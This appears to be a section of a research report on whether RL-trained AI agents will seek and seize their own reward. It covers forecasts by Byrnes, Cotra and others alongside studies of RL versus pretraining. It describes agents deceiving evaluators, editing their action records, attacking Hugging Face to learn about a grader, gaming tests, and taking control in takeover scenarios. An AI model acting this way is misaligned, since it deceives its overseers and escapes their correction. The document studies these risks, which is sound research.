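As far as outsiders can tell, no frontier agent yet pursues reward steadily over a long horizon. People who expect such agents therefore argue mostly from what a system would need to do things no AI can do today, such as running a growing company for years without help. They usually argue that it would have to hold on to some goal in the world and keep searching for ways to reach it. That this goal would be the agent's own reward is a further claim, which some of them don't make.

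### Byrnes's two routes to impressive feats

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues this most boldly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), written as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes mainly studies what he calls brain-like AI, an RL agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

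1. An AI that founds and runs companies for years, or invents new sciences, can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain things to happen and searching for actions that bring them about. The other is imitating skilled people.
3. Today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation.
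4. Imitation can't take a system far beyond the data that people have produced, and a superintelligence would have to go there.
5. A superintelligence will therefore run on consequentialism. Either someone will alter language models until they do, or someone will invent a different kind of system.
6. Consequentialist systems are ruthless unless their designers do something special to prevent it, and nobody yet knows what to do.

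Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence will, by default, lie and cheat whenever that serves its goals. He expects superintelligence to be a new kind of system, but says this hardly affects the conclusion.

He uses "ruthlessness" to describe what a search process does to a mild-sounding objective. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "maximize the probability that the human is happy", and forcibly drugging the human is one way to do that. His evidence is that people who built RL and planning systems before language models became dominant learned that such systems exploit any loophole their designers leave. He doesn't object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

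Commenters asked why there should be only two routes. Byrnes granted that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doubts it leads to superintelligence. He added that he would probably have heard of any other plausible approach, which is a weak reason to think the list is complete. One commenter noted that people learn from surprising observations without copying anyone or pursuing a goal. A system trained to predict telescope images could likewise learn facts that nobody has written down, with no aim beyond accuracy. But knowing what will happen doesn't determine what to do, so the second premise is stronger as a claim about choosing actions than as a claim about gaining knowledge.

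The third premise is empirical. Byrnes argues that RL's growing share of training compute does not refute it, because compute is the wrong measure. In his view, the premise would fail only if RL mattered so much that the effects of pretraining became irrelevant. Ord's estimate that RL supplies far less information per token than pretraining supports him, and o1's large gain from very little RL suggests that most of the ability was present before RL. Byrnes cites several studies that reach similar conclusions.

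He also said that a well-behaved model trained by RL alone, with no pretraining, would definitely confuse him. A well-behaved model whose written reasoning RL had made unreadable in any language probably would too. He was less sure about a case in which RL produced results that the pretrained model would reach with a probability of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however cleverly one sampled from it.

Long tasks easily produce such small probabilities. If a pretrained model picks the right step one time in ten, it completes a 100-step task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. RL that made each step 99% reliable would raise this to 37%, although the model could already produce every step. Byrnes allows for clever sampling, and a sampler that recognized good steps could assemble the whole solution from the pretrained model's outputs. But most long tasks have no checker for each step, so it would be hard to tell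 whether a result met his condition.

### Are consequentialists ruthless?

Several commenters challenged the sixth premise by pointing out that people plan and build civilizations, yet most aren't sociopaths. Byrnes replied that evolution gave people social instincts and that AI developers don't know how to do the same for AI. He thinks a method probably exists and is looking for one, but he isn't certain, because becoming kind might require growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

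One commenter suggested that people became trustworthy because other people were good at spotting frauds, and that AI judges could apply the same pressure to AI agents. Suppose that cheating gains an agent 1 point if nobody notices and costs 20 if someone does. If *q* is the chance of getting away with it, cheating pays when

*q* > 20 × (1 − *q*)

or *q* > 95%. An agent that can't tell one opportunity from another should be honest unless its judges miss nearly everything. An agent that can tell will cheat only in the cases where it is almost sure of success, even if the judges catch most cheats. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to know what its judges look for, and then nothing stops a schemer from copying whatever behavior an honest agent would show. The commenter expected judges to improve along with the agents, as people's judgment of one another did. Neither offered evidence about which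 would improve faster, and the sixth premise depends heavily on that.

### The sealed box

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which Byrnes defends with a thought experiment. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore, and the box is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, people invented writing, science and industry without anyone supplying new training data. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could never make comparable progress in the box.

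The models might keep their discoveries in very long context windows, but Byrnes doubts that this would work. His example is a model trained before linear algebra was invented, which would have to learn matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and dozens of connected ideas from its context alone, then build new fields on top of them.

If the discoveries have to go into the weights instead, there must be a way to choose which ones to keep. A model that trains on whatever it rates as correct can become more confident without learning anything. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to one explanation of a result and 40% to another. It generates many answers with a setting that favors the likelier explanation, then trains on them. If that setting squares the odds, its confidence in the first explanation rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds, with no new evidence. If it instead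 samples the explanations at their original probabilities, training in the ideal case leaves its confidence unchanged.

Byrnes infers that the choice of what to keep has to depend on consequences, which would introduce ruthlessness. He adds that the original training would matter less and less. If that training counts as one unit and each century in the box adds another, it makes up 1% of the total after 99 centuries.

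The commenters' objections concern different parts of this:

- **Imitating the inventors.** People invent things, so a good enough imitation of people should too, and would come with human restraint. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't learn from such examples how Joe changes over the month in a way that carries over to a subject nobody has studied.
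- **Keeping notes.** Perhaps people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent a great deal if they wrote obsessively. Byrnes thinks they could never invent linear algebra, because it takes longer than an hour to absorb the ideas one must build on.
- **Continued character training.** Developers could devote part of every update to the model's character. If that part were 10%, it would never fall below 10% of the total, however long the box stayed shut.

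The last objection refutes the dilution calculation, but inside a sealed box the models would have to write the character lessons themselves, and if the models drifted, the lessons could drift too. The commenter proposed that models check each update against their existing character, and thought this sort of training would more likely than not keep them decent.

The step from consequences to ruthlessness is also less secure than the rest of Byrnes's argument. The scientists in the box could keep the theories that best predicted the next experiment. This is selection by prediction error, as in Tandon and colleagues' test-time training, and it doesn't reward a theory for changing the world. But the scientists would still have to choose which experiments to run and which machines to build, and Byrnes's argument is stronger for those choices.

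Developers also don't need a sealed box, because they can add new human data and corrections every week. A system that needed this help could still be extremely useful. Byrnes replies that there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can do without the help, so someone will eventually build it. His argument is a reason to expect developers to try, but not to expect such AI by any particular date.

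### The advocates of learning from experience

Some leading RL researchers want to build the kind of agent Byrnes fears. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from experience, after a period in which AI advanced by training on human data. Their paper builds on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind project, according to Crouse (2025) in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*.

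The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. Sutton wrote that researchers tend to build their own intuitions into AI systems, but that the biggest advances have come from systems that start with little built-in knowledge and use a lot of computing power to improve themselves. If he is right, later systems should also outgrow human text, since it is another form of built-in knowledge.

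A 2021 hypothesis by Silver and others goes further. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* quotes their claim that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", so that reward is enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. This only partly resembles Cohen's agent, because an observer might understand an animal's behavior as maximizing reward even if the animal never thinks about reward. Turner's account of RL allows for this.

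Silver and Sutton share Byrnes's belief that human data is not enough. Their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, since their hopes for what comes next are the opposite of his. But all three have spent years on RL, and its greatest successes, such as MuZero's, came in games that a computer can replay millions of times. The funding of Silver's company is better evidence, because it shows that someone will seriously attempt the design.

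### The gradual argument

Other researchers reach a similar forecast without claiming that there are only two routes. They start from the consequence-blindness of pretraining, which makes a language model a simulator of text with no stake in what its words bring about. RL then wears this down, to an extent that depends on three things:

- RL's share of training compared with pretraining and other imitation
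- the length of the RL tasks
- how much general problem-solving the tasks require, including dealing with the real world

In longer tasks, RL can credit each action for more of its later effects, which trains the model to pursue results. The breadth of training tasks determines whether the model also does this in unfamiliar situations. An agent that pursues distant results would then tend to seek power, because money, access and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). The early signs would look innocent, such as ignoring distractions or starting a job by logging in to the servers it will need.

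Proponents don't expect the change to come quickly, because imitation slows it. Pretraining comes before RL and seems to shape a model more strongly. A helpful, decent character also rarely interferes with earning reward, since a model can solve mathematics problems without wanting to harm anyone. But this is true only where the grader rewards honest work. On the impossible tasks that preceded the Hugging Face attack, a decent character would have lowered an agent's score.

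They nevertheless expect developers to use up the buffer. The leading laboratory might train AI on long tasks to speed up its own research. If it held back, a rival might train on long tasks and take the lead. Or the leader might use its safer models to advise governments on restraining everyone else. But those models weren't trained for long-term results, so their advice might produce weak rules that some third developer could evade.

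The evidence so far only partly fits this forecast. RL's share has grown, but Shah expects episodes to stay short, and demand for practice tasks is highest in coding. If a dangerous agent needs a large share of RL, long episodes, and a wide range of tasks, slow growth in any one of them delays it.

The competitive step also assumes that training on long tasks improves models quickly enough to decide a race. A model learns little from a single final score on a month of work, so a laboratory might gain more by training on many short tasks and relying on the ability to carry over to long ones, unless rewards for partial progress make long episodes worthwhile.

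### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

Some researchers have argued since 2023 that being good at long tasks is almost the same property as wanting things. They were responding to people who said that language models had few desires of their own, and that anyone who had predicted dangerous agents should change their mind. The researchers replied that the models lacked desires because they were still bad at long projects.

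These researchers define a system as wanting an outcome if it keeps steering back toward it from many starting points and around many obstacles, as a chess program does when it wins whatever its opponent plays. Long projects require this kind of steering because nobody can write out a complete plan in advance. A plan covering every case for 20 experiments in a row, each with five possible results, would need about 95 trillion branches. It is far easier to keep the goal fixed and decide what to do after each result.

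Critics accept most of this but say that the word "want" implies too much. A language model will look for ways around obstacles to whatever goal a user gives it, and will do the same for the opposite goal if asked. Arguments about takeover depend on the AI having a goal that persists when its instructions change. A company could also reach a six-month goal with an agent that people rate every hour on how promising its work looks, and that agent would not need to care about the result in month six. MONA has the same structure.

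Defenders reply that such a system does want things, and that its wants happen to be visible and easy to replace. The remaining disagreement is about whether this will last as developers do more RL, which is an empirical question. Agents that work for hours and stop when asked are evidence for the critics, because these tasks are long by 2023 standards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer are evidence for the defenders, because nobody had told them to pursue that goal.

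### Cotra's 2022 forecast

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate that attack, published the forecast that comes closest to predicting reward seizure by a language model. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex learns first to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to earn reward on a wide variety of tasks scored by people, games and other programs. Alex maximizes the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of each episode.

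Cotra expected Alex to understand its own training and to "play the training game", looking safe while deceiving its evaluators whenever that earned more reward. Once many copies were doing research in the outside world, people would lose track of what the copies were doing. Alex's best plan would then be to take permanent control of its rewards and defend that control. She argued that a takeover was more likely than not if developers raced ahead, this training method kept working at larger scales, and companies took only basic precautions. She presented these as simplifying assumptions and did not predict that all three would hold.

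Developers have since trained models in roughly the order Cotra described. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the forecast, she wrote that Alex would have read a great deal about RL before its RL began, so it might start maximizing reward almost at once. Turner later accepted this argument. The appendices also describe Alex editing the record of its actions before evaluators see it. Cotra called this speculative, but disguising records was one of the projects that agents pursued in July 2026.

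Other parts have held up less well. She described Alex as a network with a bank of stored internal states that it could search during an episode lasting millions of steps. Today's agents mostly rely on a context window and written notes, and she did foresee the notes. Alex also kept training on reward after release. Outside this simplified story, her best guess was that developers would train large models continuously, with no clear line between training and deployment. Cursor has come close to this with Composer, but most leading developers still freeze the weights of each version they release.

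Cotra also described experiments that could change her mind. Researchers would show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and design RL that should reward using it, such as a prize for approaching red objects. They would then correctly predict that the model would do something else, such as approach purple objects. Many such predictions would show that people understand where training fails to produce reward maximizers. The o3 experiments instead support her view, because further RL made that model's behavior depend more on what it believed about its grader.

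### From outcomes to reward

Most of these arguments conclude that advanced agents will pursue outcomes. An agent that wants to cure a disease by any means could be as dangerous as one that wants a high score, but it would relate differently to its grader. The researchers who link long tasks to wanting expect this difference because, like Turner, they think an agent's goals will probably be a mix of things that correlated with success in training.

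Whether an agent would seize its reward process depends on what it pursues and on whether anyone is still scoring it:

| What the agent pursues | If developers keep training it on reward | If its weights are frozen and it sees no score |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward | Control would keep the score high for as long as it looks ahead | There is nothing to capture, unless it believes training continues |
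| An outcome in the world | Control would stop training from changing its goal | It has no special interest in the grader, but may seek power for other reasons |
| The user's current task | Control helps only if the grader gets in the way | It has no reason to touch the grader |

The outcome-seeker in the middle column is in the position Pope described for Turner's robot. Succeeding in Byrnes's box requires continual learning, so an agent that succeeded there would probably be in that column too.

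Training on a wide range of tasks is more directly linked to reward-seeking. One critic of the 2023 argument thought that a system that scores well in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that always comes with it. Cold Takes cites an experiment in which the confusion in Turner's maze example occurred with yellow gems, and varying the color would make it less likely. Across thousands of unrelated tasks, few goals are consistent with every success, but "do what the instructions ask" fits nearly as well as "get a high score". More variety separates these two goals only if it includes cases where the grader makes mistakes, and training on those cases favors seeking a high score.

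### Whether the forecasts support each other

Byrnes's argument and the gradual argument point to similar agents for partly incompatible reasons. Byrnes thinks language models will probably never manage open-ended discovery, so something else will replace them. In the gradual argument, RL turns language models themselves into long-horizon agents. Someone might give Byrnes's scenario a 40% chance and the gradual one 30%, for 70% in total. If new results then suggested that RL was making language models pursue distant outcomes, the 30% should rise, but part of the increase should come out of the 40%, because the results would also make a new kind of system less necessary. Raising both estimates would count the same evidence twice.

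The o3 results and the Hugging Face incident therefore support Cotra and the gradual argument more than Byrnes, whose premises imply little about how today's models behave. For the same reason, well-behaved language models are only weak evidence against him. He acknowledges in the dialogue that he has no direct evidence either way about superintelligence. If language models' progress on long tasks stalled, that would favor his forecast over the gradual one. Steady progress with no increase in reward-seeking would count against both the gradual argument and the claim that long tasks require wanting.

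Silver's company may provide a better test of Byrnes's view. Byrnes said that a well-behaved agent would confuse him if it met certain conditions, and an agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience would meet, or nearly meet, the first of them. The agent would also have to be capable, because a weak agent may behave well only for lack of opportunity.

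## Why do others expect imitation-heavy, frozen models to keep dominating?

The systems that developers sell today learned most of what they know by predicting human text, and most of them run with weights that don't change in use. People who expect this design to last usually rely on some mixture of three claims:

- Imitation supplies most of a model's ability, and RL mainly makes that ability more reliable.
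- Imitation supplies most of a model's character, so even an assistant with a lot of RL behaves like someone from its training text.
- Costs and customers favor the design, so developers will keep it.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model could get its skill from human text and still learn from RL to pursue high scores from its grader, and a developer could freeze a model's weights after any amount of RL.

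### Many attempts from the base model

An ordinary test gives a model one attempt at each problem. If the model's score rises after RL, it may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. To tell these apart, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The paper compared open models, mostly with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL on problems with checkable answers.

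The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

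To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. RL raises this chance to 80% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48% of them on average and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only 60%, but the base model solves about 99.9% (1 − 0.95¹²⁸).

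A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school-level problems, the base model's correct answers included sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 it had rarely solved. The pattern was the same for programs, which are harder to get right by luck. The claim that the base model already contained the trained model's solutions is less well supported, because the most direct test used only two problems.

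If RL mostly concentrates a model on answers it already finds likely, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the fourth powers are 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, and the most likely answer's share rises to 61%.

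Nobody can list every possible answer, so they approximate the result. The model writes 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or discards the rewrite according to how likely the base model finds each version. After ten such tries, it moves on to the next 192 tokens. The procedure uses no grader and never changes the weights. These are the scores for one 7-billion-parameter model:

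| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, favoring its likeliest next tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model with rewriting | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Favoring the most likely next tokens recovered two thirds of RL's gain in mathematics. Rewriting recovered most of the rest, but generated almost nine times as many tokens. The programming result is weaker evidence for rewriting, because the RL covered only mathematics.

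### Knowing when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they found a pattern that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes it write that kind of sentence. They then had the base model solve problems, and wherever the two models would have written different tokens, the trained model's internal activity determined which pattern to add.

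Steering only 5% to 12% of the base models' tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap between them and their RL-trained versions. Adding patterns of a randomly chosen type closed 20% to 28%. For models trained by distillation, steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also come from limits in how they found the patterns.

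The average hides a drop among larger models. These are the results for RL-trained models on the same kind of competition mathematics:

| Model size (parameters) | Base | Steered base | After RL | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

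Steering recovered about 90% of the two larger models' gains from RL on easier school problems, but on hard problems it couldn't reproduce up to half of those gains. The steered model also had the trained model's judgment available at every token, so the base model was never working alone.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows the same process more cleanly in a controlled experiment. The researchers used arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers taught a small model by imitation to work forward, backward, or in a random mixture of the two, and then applied RL on longer problems.

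The forward-only model stalled at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, because RL taught it which method suited which problem. RL also made the methods more accurate but never produced a new one.

None of this makes reward seizure less plausible, because RL only needs to select a strategy the model has already learned, and working out what the grader checks is probably one such strategy.

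### Abilities the base model lacked

These studies have a built-in difficulty. In a common algorithm called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the credit for each attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (spread of rewards in the group)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. RL with pass-or-fail scores will therefore mostly improve what a model can already do, unless someone helps it toward its first successes.

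Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, based on an old Flash game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then helped the model start learning by rewarding it for the fraction of tests its program passed, and later switched back to pass-or-fail. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

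The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. Defenders of the imitation view could say that it might have succeeded eventually, but Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. When RL raises such a low success rate to near certainty, it matters little in practice whether the ability was new.

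Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a little imitation to get past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a stronger model's reasoning on about 20 of these problems and then ran RL. The share of problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Because the method included imitation, the result doesn't show that RL alone can get past the limit.

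*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged RL improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics. These gains fit either view, because we can't tell from a better score whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

The results also depend on what developers train on. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each, but that models usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their scores stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness on problems that need an unconventional solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills. It recommends training on checkable tasks with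 many steps, which would make models more capable but also lengthen episodes.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the dispute as unresolved. It reports a rough consensus that RL sharpens a model's choices where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the limit of its ability.

### What frontier progress adds

All of these experiments used small models, and most used short problems. Frontier developers do far more RL, on longer tasks. OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 offer a rough test of what that RL achieves. Pretraining changed little in that time, yet METR's estimate of the task horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most of that gain must have come from post-training, which includes imitation of good solutions as well as RL.

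This doesn't refute the idea that RL mostly improves reliability, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. RL could make an ineffective software agent useful without teaching it any new kind of step. Some of the progress in mathematics has been of this kind. For example, GPT-5.2 needed far fewer tokens than o4-mini to reach the same score on FrontierMath.

OpenAI's agents became much better at research tasks between March and October 2026, but pretraining was also improving quickly by then, so it is harder to tell how much of this progress came from RL. The claim about ability therefore holds only in a weak form. Imitation still supplies most of the individual skills, but RL determines much of what models can accomplish with them, and it probably contributes most in the long tasks that developers most want to automate.

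Steven Byrnes accepts that today's models get their abilities from imitation, but he thinks imitation will run out before superintelligence, so someone will build a system that works differently. Those who expect the present design to last are assuming that it is good enough for the work people will pay for. A company that wants invoices processed or software maintained may never reach that limit.

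### Selecting a character

Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) explains an assistant's character in a similar way. Pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, because predicting text well requires predicting what a nurse, a swindler or a fictional robot would write next. Post-training then selects one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of the selection. Suppose the candidate characters include an honest helper and a flatterer. Both would give polite, correct answers to easy questions, so training on those answers leaves the odds between them unchanged. Now suppose a user's business plan won't work, and the honest helper would say so 90% of the time and the flatterer 10%. Each training example in which the assistant says so multiplies the odds in favor of the honest helper by 9, and three examples multiply them by 729. If a grader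 rewards a faked test result, the odds shift toward a character that cheats.

If this is right, training on one habit should also change others that fit the same character. Two earlier results are consistent with that. The model trained to please the known biases of reward models began adding rhymes about its own poems, which training had never directly rewarded. After Redwood Research rewarded gpt-oss-120b for editing tests, the model also shifted much further toward the Python style its grader favored. In both cases, though, the model may have learned to use what it knew about graders, which would not require a change of character.

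Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind reads some alarming demonstrations in a similar way. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that some models that appear to scheme may be playing the kind of evil, not very competent AI found in science fiction. He also said that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding AI safety research to pretraining data so that models could help with it, but that researchers would now rather filter it out. If models learn such characters from pretraining, developers have a reason to care which AI characters the data contains.

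RL supplies far less information than pretraining, but it may need very little to change a model's character, since picking one character out of a million takes only about 20 bits.

As RL grows, behavior that fits no character in human text would count against the persona selection model. An example would be a fixation on some technical detail of the scoring software that no person or fictional machine would care about. It would also count against the model if character training worked less and less well on models with more RL. OpenAI's o3 is a warning sign because its late checkpoint kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed its grader rewarded, while a stable character would keep its word either way.

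However, that training run included no safety training, so nobody had tried to select a trustworthy character. A more direct test would give the early and late checkpoints the same character training and repeat the experiment. If the late checkpoint still followed its grader, that would suggest RL can override the trained character, which would then offer little protection. The Hugging Face incident poses a similar problem for the model, because at least one agent refused to join an attack that hundreds of others carried out. Either post-training had left several characters available, or the situation influenced the agents' behavior more than their character did.

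### Would an agent that values reward seize it?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different step, from having a goal to taking power to achieve it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often merge: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

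This is no answer to Cohen's argument if an agent cares about nothing except reward, because such an agent has no competing value to hold it back. It matters for agents that value reward among other things, which is what a mixture of imitation and RL seems likely to produce. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points per step by honest work and could earn 1 by controlling its grader, and that it counts disempowering people as a loss of 1,000 points. Even if seizure were instant and certain to work, it would pay only when

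0.2 × *T* > 1,000

or with more than 5,000 steps left. A modest regard for people is enough to stop an agent with a short horizon, but a long enough horizon outweighs any fixed amount of it. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping" and says that nobody has shown that developers will build agents prone to it. A developer that stretched its agents' horizons without strengthening their other values would be moving toward it.

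Thorstad also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to make the crude mistakes in the classic examples. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people would object to, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act under pressure to get a high score. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and carried it out anyway.

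Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), points out that the function that training rewards can differ from whatever the trained model pursues internally. This supports Turner's view that RL doesn't automatically produce an agent that aims at reward. Thorstad also objects that some well-known theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the agents' designers. They show at most that designers must use some judgment, but the question is how agents will behave given the choices designers actually make.

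Given these objections, we can't safely infer that a system will seize reward just because its developer used RL. But the objections are less reassuring about a system trained almost entirely by RL, with a long horizon and little human text, because it might have few values that compete with reward.

### What the present design saves

The economic argument is that scaling RL further is expensive. If a developer already spends $100 million each on pretraining and RL, another tenfold increase in RL would add $900 million. Ord's estimates suggest that the improvement would be modest, and the money could instead go to pretraining, which is again improving quickly. This is a good reason to expect RL's share to rise more slowly than it did in 2025, but it doesn't give much reason to expect the share to fall, since developers can look for better RL algorithms and partial rewards instead of simply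 buying more compute.

Distillation could also keep imitation dominant. A few leading developers could pay for heavy RL while many others train models to imitate the results. Most of the world's models might then have had little RL of their own, even though the most capable had a great deal. Those few models matter more for reward seizure, because the argument applies to the most capable agents.

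The argument for frozen weights is stronger, because every update brings new costs for testing and serving the changed weights. Customers benefit from frozen weights too. Suppose a bank spends three months checking that a model handles loan applications correctly. If the weights then changed every night, those checks would cover only an earlier version of the model.

Demand for predictability also discourages some kinds of reward hacking, such as Composer asking questions to avoid risky edits. But an agent that hides its mistakes may look more predictable than one that admits them.

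The economic case against continual learning is stronger than the case against the other features that make reward seizure plausible, because freezing a model's weights at release doesn't limit how much RL the developer uses beforehand or how long the training episodes are.

Even that case has exceptions. Cursor already retrains often on users' responses. Byrnes describes a market for AI that works without human help, which gives investors a reason to fund systems that would do badly as predictable assistants. David Silver's company already has funding and can continue without the rest of the industry's agreement.

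### How long it might last

There are few explicit forecasts that the design will last. Shah's prediction that training episodes will stay within a week or a month is the clearest, but it covers only one feature. According to one reader's summary of the interview, Shah also thinks that pretraining supplies most of today's abilities, that RL mainly reinforces what is already there, and that people will be able to monitor models' written reasoning for about another four years. Designs that would end this monitoring perform worse for now, and developers need an architecture that can process text in parallel.

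That forecast is about architecture and readable reasoning, so it bears only indirectly on the report's question. Models could keep writing out their reasoning for four years while RL came to dominate their training. The forecast still matters for reward seizure, because developers who can read an agent's reasoning are more likely to notice it planning against its grader.

The same reader objected that Shah takes comfort from the present design when its limits should worry him. If AI has to change fundamentally before it can do the things people fear, good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about later ones. Shah partly agrees, saying in the interview that success in aligning current systems isn't much evidence about future ones, because the problems that worry him, such as overseeing a model whose arguments people can't follow, have barely appeared. His team usually prepares for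 problems between three months and five years away. Byrnes is arguing about a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to build, so Shah could be right about the next five years and Byrnes about what comes after.
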